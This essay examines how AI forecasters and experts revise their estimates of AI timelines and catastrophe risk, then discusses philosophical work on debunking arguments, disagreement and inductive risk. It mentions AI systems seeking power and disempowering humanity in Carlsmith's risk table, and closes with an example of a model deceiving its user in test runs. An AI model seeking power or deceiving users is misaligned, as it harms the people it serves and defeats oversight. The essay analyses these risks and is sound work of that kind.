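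By August the group was dissatisfied with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing programmers, or whether any finite length does. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. To forecast uplift, they extrapolated only the extra speed. For example, if programmers now work at 1.5 times their old pace, the extra is 0.5. If the extra doubled every six months, programmers would work at twice their old pace after six months, three times after a year and five times after eighteen months. The forecaster still has to decide what speed would amount to replacing programmers.

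The dates hardly changed, and the group became somewhat more confident in them. A second method is useful because it can check the first, as Essen's microwave measurements checked earlier optical measurements of the speed of light. The check is weaker for forecasts, because a forecaster who already has a date in mind can choose how much uplift counts as full automation, and that choice affects the result.

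### The November 2026 revision

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that before 2029 there would be a superhuman AI researcher, which the group defines as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In the update, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

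Evidence explains this revision well. In December 2025 the group had lowered its expectations of how much AI would speed up its own development, and METR had now estimated this speed-up and found it high. But METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. If the true rate is 1.3 times, AI is speeding up development by a factor of only about 1.2. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, though they thought these very unlikely to affect their main conclusions.

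In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi thought the new dates were a move in the right direction, but that people should have reached them months earlier because AI companies had already described how quickly they were progressing. He asked what forecasters had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If they thought METR would probably confirm the companies' claims, they should have made most of the revision beforehand. He also thought some people were now going too far, and gave a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

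A forecaster could answer that the companies have reasons to exaggerate, so their claims are weak evidence and confirmation from outsiders is much stronger. Whether that excuses the delay depends on how likely each forecaster thought METR was to confirm the claims. They could have written down that probability before the report came out.

Over the whole series, the AI Futures Project moved its estimate later twice and then earlier three times, so three of the last four revisions went in the same direction as the one before. Slow revision would produce this pattern, but four coin tosses would give at least three heads 5 times in 16 by chance, so this is very weak evidence of slow revision.

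### A crowd's forecast

On Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts for accuracy, volunteers have for years predicted when "weakly general AI" will arrive. In spring 2022 their median date moved years earlier within weeks, as Google and DeepMind announced PaLM and Gato, two unusually versatile systems. Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved later, although AI systems kept improving.

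The forecasters may have moved their dates later because they were disappointed by what AI could do, or because they were following better-known people who did the same in 2025. However, a forecaster who thinks a discovery is equally likely every year would also have moved her date eleven months later over that period if she had learned only that it hadn't happened yet. Only a larger change would suggest that she had become more pessimistic about progress.

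The question's conditions could also make the date later. A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company might have a system that could do all this but see no reason to prove it. A forecaster who realises this could move her date later without having learned anything new about AI.

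The median can also change because different people are forecasting, particularly since Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Separate figures for people who forecast in both July and August would remove that problem. It would be even more useful if each of them wrote a sentence explaining why they changed their forecast.

### Carlsmith

Individuals who publish the steps behind a risk estimate are easier to follow. In 2021 Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach his 5% for a catastrophe by 2070:

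| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced AI systems become possible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% |

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%. Faster progress alone can't explain the increase, because even certainty about the first step would have raised the product only to about 8%. He must have changed at least one of the other probabilities or stopped relying on multiplying them. His announcement gave only the new total, so we can't tell which.

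He explained in an essay a year later that he had not expected to feel so calm if such systems existed. That may be accurate, but by then he had also seen GPT-4 and the public reaction to it, and people explaining an old decision can easily give reasons that come from later events. He may also have deferred to the reviewers of his report, whom he had asked for their estimates. But these ranged from Thorstad's one in five million to above 70%, so deferring to the reviewers as a group would not obviously have raised his own estimate.

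### Hinton

Hinton's published estimates seem to have fallen over time. People have quoted him as giving a figure of 50%. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

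He may be no less worried than before. The 50% was his independent impression, and he has said he gives a lower number because other experts disagree with him. The later figures also cover different periods. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% to 20% chance over thirty years is about 3.5% to 7% over ten, so a 10% chance within a decade would be an increase.

Hinton was also judging a number already in the news. Hubinger had just given more than 10% for the same event and period, and someone who calls 10% reasonable might say the same of 5% or 20%. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. NDTV reported his comment on the number as a statement that there is a 10% chance. To tell whether he has changed his mind, we would need his answers to the same question over several years, both before and after he allows for other people's views.

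Paul Christiano's revisions are also hard to measure, because his recent statement doesn't give a number. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without tying it to the near term. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He evidently thinks the danger is closer than he did in 2023, but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 50%.

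### LeCun and Yudkowsky

LeCun has dismissed the risk throughout. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that engineers will design more capable systems to obey people. In January 2022 he said that no model, however large, could learn from text alone that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

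That should have made him less sure of what language models can't learn. It need not have changed his risk estimate much, because that depends largely on his belief that engineers will keep control. Attachment to a view he had defended in public, or his job at Meta, would also explain why he didn't change his estimate. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. If he still puts the risk near zero, his Meta salary was probably not the reason, though he now has a commercial interest in people believing that language models are a dead end.

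Yudkowsky's estimate has been just as steady, at the other end of the scale. International Business Times describes him as rejecting "a polite percentage" and claiming instead that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. He too misjudged language models, and said in 2023 that GPT-4 had got further than he had expected such methods to go. He could reply that his argument never depended on the method, because he expects any system that can rewrite itself to lose the goals its developers trained into it. But fear or years of public campaigning would also keep his estimate steady.

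Nothing so far directly tests either man's main claim, and people with such extreme estimates can respond properly to evidence without anyone noticing. Someone at 99% who sees a reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of one half should move to 98%. Someone at 0.1% who sees an alarming result with a ratio of 2 should move to 0.2%, and would still tell an interviewer that the risk is effectively zero. The changes are easier to see as odds, which fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1 for the first person and rise from about 1:1,000 to 1:500 for the second.

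## Whether learning the cause of an estimate is a reason to change it

LeCun's job at Meta and Yudkowsky's years of campaigning might each help explain why the man's risk estimate has hardly moved. Critics often treat an explanation like this as a refutation, and a person who finds one for her own estimate may feel that she ought to give it up. Philosophers call this reasoning a debunking argument. Applied to oneself, it goes:

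1. Something unrelated to whether AI is dangerous caused my risk estimate.
2. Estimates with causes of that kind are unreliable.
3. So I should revise my estimate.

Anyone who applied this argument consistently would have to revise almost everything she believes. As Katia Vavova points out in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), every belief reflects some factor that has no bearing on whether it is true, such as where the person grew up. Some of these influences are harmful and others aren't, so we need a way to tell them apart.

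### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge whether a claim is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the idea because it explained how benzene behaves. Similarly, if a researcher first started worrying about AI because of a film, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

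A debunking argument avoids the genetic fallacy if its conclusion is only about how far to trust an estimate. Someone who learns that her friend chose a 10% chance of rain by rolling dice has learned nothing about the weather, but she should stop relying on the figure. The dice matter because nothing else supports the number, whereas chemists could test the ring structure for benzene that Kekulé said came to him in a dream. AI risk estimates usually fall between these two cases. A researcher can publish her arguments for others to check, but her final number also depends on her judgement of how strong they are, and her history is relevant to whether others should trust that judgement.

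The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a belief is unreliable because its cause is unrelated to whether it is true. A child's family teaches her that the Earth is round, whereas flat-earthers would have taught her something else. Her birth into that family has no bearing on the shape of the Earth, but it led her to a belief for which she now has overwhelming evidence. Similarly, a student might join a safety laboratory because it is close to her parents' house, and then learn a great deal about AI there.

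### Oxford or Harvard

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen described his discomfort about why he held one of his philosophical beliefs. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers distinguished analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, rejected the distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments hard and decided they were not good. But philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe that this was an accident. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to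 think it sound.

Cohen did have reasons for his view, but it worried him that he could not honestly say they were better than those of someone at Harvard. He thought that a person lacks good reason to believe one of two rival claims if she can't justifiably think her grounds are better than those of people who believe the other. If so, many ordinary religious, political and theoretical beliefs are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept, and he wasn't sure his argument was sound.

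He considered the reply that he had learned a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than an outsider could see. This would explain why intelligent people disagree, but it didn't help him defend his side, because students at Harvard had presumably learned an equally deep case against it. The same reply is tempting in debates about AI. A safety researcher may have spent years on arguments that an engineer knows only from newspapers, while the engineer has spent those years building systems that the researcher knows only as a user.

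In an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot considers Cohen's argument fallacious. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about the same example, argues that the example needs more detail. If the two sides' reasons are equally strong, and each side is just more familiar with its own, Cohen should lose confidence immediately. But a correlation between school and opinion doesn't show that the reasons are equally strong, since one school may have taught the subject better. Cohen's argument also treats belief as all or nothing. A person who can't tell whether her grounds are better than her rival's isn't justified in siding firmly with either view, but she can still give a probability in between.

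The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who discover that their upbringing led them to a belief can count this as luck if their evidence really supports the belief. Vavova replies that this would let them ignore even the most damning evidence of error. A woman who learns that somebody hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is a fact about her and not about Maine.

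### White's reply

Roger White argued in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that discoveries like Cohen's give little reason for doubt beyond the disagreement itself. Cohen already knew that able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, and this was reason enough to worry. To test this, White imagined that Harvard had no graduate students but would have taught any it had to reject the distinction. He thought Cohen should still worry, but perhaps only because clever professors can argue persuasively for false views, and Harvard's professors disagreed with Oxford's. If White is right, a sceptic who has already allowed for the opinions of worried colleagues needn't adjust his own opinion much further when he learns that his employer helped shape it.

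Vavova objects that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, a citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt her beliefs, even if everyone else shared them. White's defenders could say that she disagrees with the person she would have been without the brainwashing. But for any belief, we can imagine someone who disagrees with it, so White's defenders would have to explain why this imaginary disagreement matters more than the rest.

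Vavova regards disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence of error, which often point to different mistakes. When two people get different answers to a sum, redoing it is useful because one of them has probably made a careless mistake. Rechecking is less useful to a researcher whose training affects which arguments she finds convincing, because her training will also affect how convincing she finds them the second time.

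### Vavova's principle

Vavova proposes that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should revise your confidence accordingly, insofar as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data in a particular way. There is a 50% chance that you saw the cues, and you need to judge your reliability without relying on your opinion of pet therapy. So you can't argue that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy works and you believe it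 works. Somebody might have primed the experimenter too, but she doesn't need to worry because she has no reason to think so.

Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would require people to revise a belief unless they had independent reason to think themselves reliable. Nobody could meet this standard for all of their beliefs at once, since nobody can set all of them aside and still prove that they aren't a brain in a vat.

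Under her principle, whether Cohen should have changed his view depends on the details. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, but their students had reached opposite conclusions, so something had misled one group, and he had reason to think it might be his own. Suppose instead that Quine was so charismatic that his Harvard students copied him, while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. Cohen could then have kept his view, because he would have had a reason independent of the distinction itself to trust Oxford more.

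It can be hard to say which reasons are independent, and Vavova acknowledges that this part of her proposal needs more work. For example, a worried researcher may sincerely think that her low opinion of a sceptical colleague's judgement has nothing to do with AI risk. But if she formed that opinion by watching him dismiss the danger, she is relying on the view in dispute.

The principle also seems too lenient towards dogmatists. Vavova accepts that it would not require revision from someone whose other beliefs all rested on the disputed one, because that person would have nothing to check it against. Nobody's beliefs about AI are quite like this, but a campaigner who judges every expert and institution by whether they recognise the danger has fewer independent beliefs to test her estimate against than somebody less committed. The same is true of a sceptic who judges them all by whether they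 have fallen for the hype.

Permissivists, philosophers who think the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, could say that an influence is harmless if it only led a person to one reasonable opinion rather than another. Vavova answers that such a person might still be breaking her own standards, for example if she normally waits for several studies before believing a medical claim but accepts a single demonstration from a friend in AI safety. A philosopher interviewed by the philosophy website 3:16 AM gives another answer, using the example of two equally educated meteorologists who have the same data but make opposite forecasts for tomorrow. Both forecasts may be reasonable, but they can't both be right, so this philosopher thinks the disagreement casts doubt on the meteorologists' reliability, not on their rationality.

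### Two researchers

Nora did an AI safety fellowship where nearly everyone was worried, and she puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 30%. Victor works for an AI developer among colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated, and he puts it at 2%. Each realises that in the other's place they would probably have given the other's estimate.

To correct for these influences, Nora and Victor would have to know whether each one raised or lowered their estimates. Nora's friends probably raised hers, but her wish to sound moderate to outsiders may have lowered it. Victor's salary could have moved his estimate in either direction, since AI companies can gain from both reassurance and alarm. Correcting for only one influence can make an estimate worse. Suppose that the evidence warrants 30%, that Nora's wish to sound moderate halved her odds, and that her friends then doubled them. Her estimate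 would be back at 30%, and correcting only for her friends would lower it to about 18%.

Now suppose that each of them sees an even chance that their surroundings have distorted their judgement, but has no idea in which direction. If there is a distortion, they think it equally likely to have made their odds ten times too high or ten times too low. They should then average the estimates that their evidence might really warrant:

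| Present estimate | If the odds are ten times too high | If the odds are ten times too low | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor: 2% | 0.2% | 17% | 5% |
| Nora: 30% | 4% | 81% | 36% |
| Someone at 90% | 47% | 99% | 82% |

The same doubt raises Victor's and Nora's estimates and lowers only the estimate of the person at 90%. Someone at 2% is very confident that there will be no catastrophe, so becoming less confident raises his estimate. The size of these changes depends on assuming a tenfold error in the odds. If the error were equally likely to be 20 percentage points up or down, Nora would stay at 30%.

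A person who finds that her whole argument for an event is worthless should return to the estimate she would have given without it, which may not be near 50%. If she calculated a 10% chance that a comet will hit the Earth this year and then found a mistake in the calculation, she should go back to a tiny probability. It is much harder for Nora and Victor to say what they would think about AI without the arguments they learned from their colleagues.

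Nora and Victor can, however, tell from each other's estimates which way to move. If neither has an independent reason to trust their own judgement more, Nora should move down and Victor should move up. They would meet at 16% if they averaged their probabilities, or at about 9% if they averaged their log odds. White's reply fits this case fairly well, because they are changing their estimates in response to the disagreement. Learning about their own backgrounds mainly makes it harder for each to assume that the other is the biased one.

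Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what other people tell us by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can help us rationally keep a belief that others dispute. Nora and Victor can each attribute a bias to the other, she because of his salary and he because of her friends. She needs an independent reason to think that his judgement is more distorted than hers before she gives his estimate less weight than her own.

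Old forecasts could give Nora or Victor a reason, independent of any argument about catastrophe, to change their estimates. If Nora's colleagues had repeatedly predicted AI accidents that didn't happen, while Victor's colleagues had forecast them accurately, she would have a reason to lower her estimate. If Victor's colleagues had repeatedly failed to predict accidents that did happen, he would have a reason to raise his. Nora might also find a note from before the fellowship in which she put the risk at 10%. If she had read all the same arguments by then and learned nothing new afterwards, the rise to 30% probably came from her surroundings.

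Often no such evidence exists. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the discovery can still be a practical reason to look into the question further. For example, Nora could spend a month with Victor's team, and Victor could read the papers her fellowship assigned. They might well end up with the same estimates, but they would have better grounds for them.

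### Clifford and James

Some people would defend an influence like hope or fear instead of correcting for it. They might say that if we can't settle from the evidence how dangerous AI is, we are entitled to go by our feelings. Philosophers have argued about this since W. K. Clifford published *The Ethics of Belief* in 1877.

Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old and has often needed repairs. The shipowner stifles his doubts by reminding himself how many voyages the ship has survived. He comes to believe sincerely that it is safe, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford held him responsible for the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe this on the evidence he had, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone,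 to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Clifford's example resembles the usual complaint about AI developers, but his rule applies equally to a campaigner who encourages her own fears and avoids reassuring results. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities, because Clifford wanted people without enough evidence to suspend judgement, and anyone who gives a probability is making a judgement. Even someone who estimates a 50% chance of extinction is judging the risk to be very high.

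William James, who listed fear, imitation and other such causes of belief, replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe*. He pointed out that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that a person who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing. He thought that our feelings may decide between two beliefs if four conditions hold:

- The choice is live, so that both beliefs seem like real possibilities to the person choosing.
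- It is forced, so that she has no way to avoid it. A choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because she can stay at home.
- It is momentous, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which may never come again.
- The evidence cannot settle it.

For many researchers, the question of AI catastrophe is live and momentous, and the evidence doesn't currently settle it. But they can give a probability, such as 5% or a range of 2% to 20%, so they aren't forced to choose between believing in catastrophe and believing in safety. James thought that scientific questions seldom force anyone to choose, so he would probably not have allowed hope or fear to set the number. A company does face a forced choice when it must either release a model on a certain day or hold it back, but it can decide using a probability, without its directors first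 having to believe that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

James also argued that believing something can help make it true. A man who assumes that others like him is friendlier, and so more likely to be liked. Similarly, a safety researcher who believes that people can learn to control AI may work harder and slightly raise their chance of success. If her confidence would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%, she can justify an estimate of 9.9%, but not 1%. Too much optimism could raise the risk if it made people neglect precautions.

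### How much evidence a warning needs

Values have a more legitimate role in deciding what to do about a risk than in estimating it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid moral judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

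We can write the rule for a simple case. Suppose that a warning would prevent the harm if the danger is real, and would do some damage as a false alarm if it isn't. A researcher should then warn people if

probability of danger > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

Someone who thinks that missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm should warn the public at any probability above 1%. Someone who thinks it would be only nine times as bad should wait until the probability is above 10%. So two people who both estimate a 5% risk can disagree about whether to warn the public because they have different values.

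Problems arise when people put these values into the number itself. Suppose a researcher who believes the risk is 5% tells an official it is 20%, to be cautious. The official thinks missing a danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so he acts on anything above 10%. He would have done nothing at 5%, but now he acts, thinking he is following his own priorities when he is following hers. An engineer who believes the risk is 20% but says 5% to prevent a panic misleads him in the opposite direction.

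The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is right. Heather Douglas developed Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which points out that scientists make many such choices before they have any result to report. One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers. Other experts who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. On a borderline slide, a pathologist who is more concerned about missing a carcinogen has a reason to report a tumour, and one who is more concerned about needless regulation has a reason not to.

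Douglas answers by distinguishing two roles for values, which she set out more fully in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In a direct role, a value is a reason to accept a claim, as when an engineer concludes that AI is safe because she wants her company to succeed. Douglas rules this out when scientists are judging evidence. In an indirect role, a value only helps determine how much evidence is enough, which she thinks is legitimate and often unavoidable.

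People who test AI systems make the same kind of choice as the pathologists. Suppose an evaluator reads records of 100 test runs and finds that the model clearly deceived its user in 10 of them and may have done so in another 20. She could report a deception rate of 10% or 30%, depending on which mistake she most wants to avoid. If she gives both counts, each reader can decide how to treat the doubtful cases.
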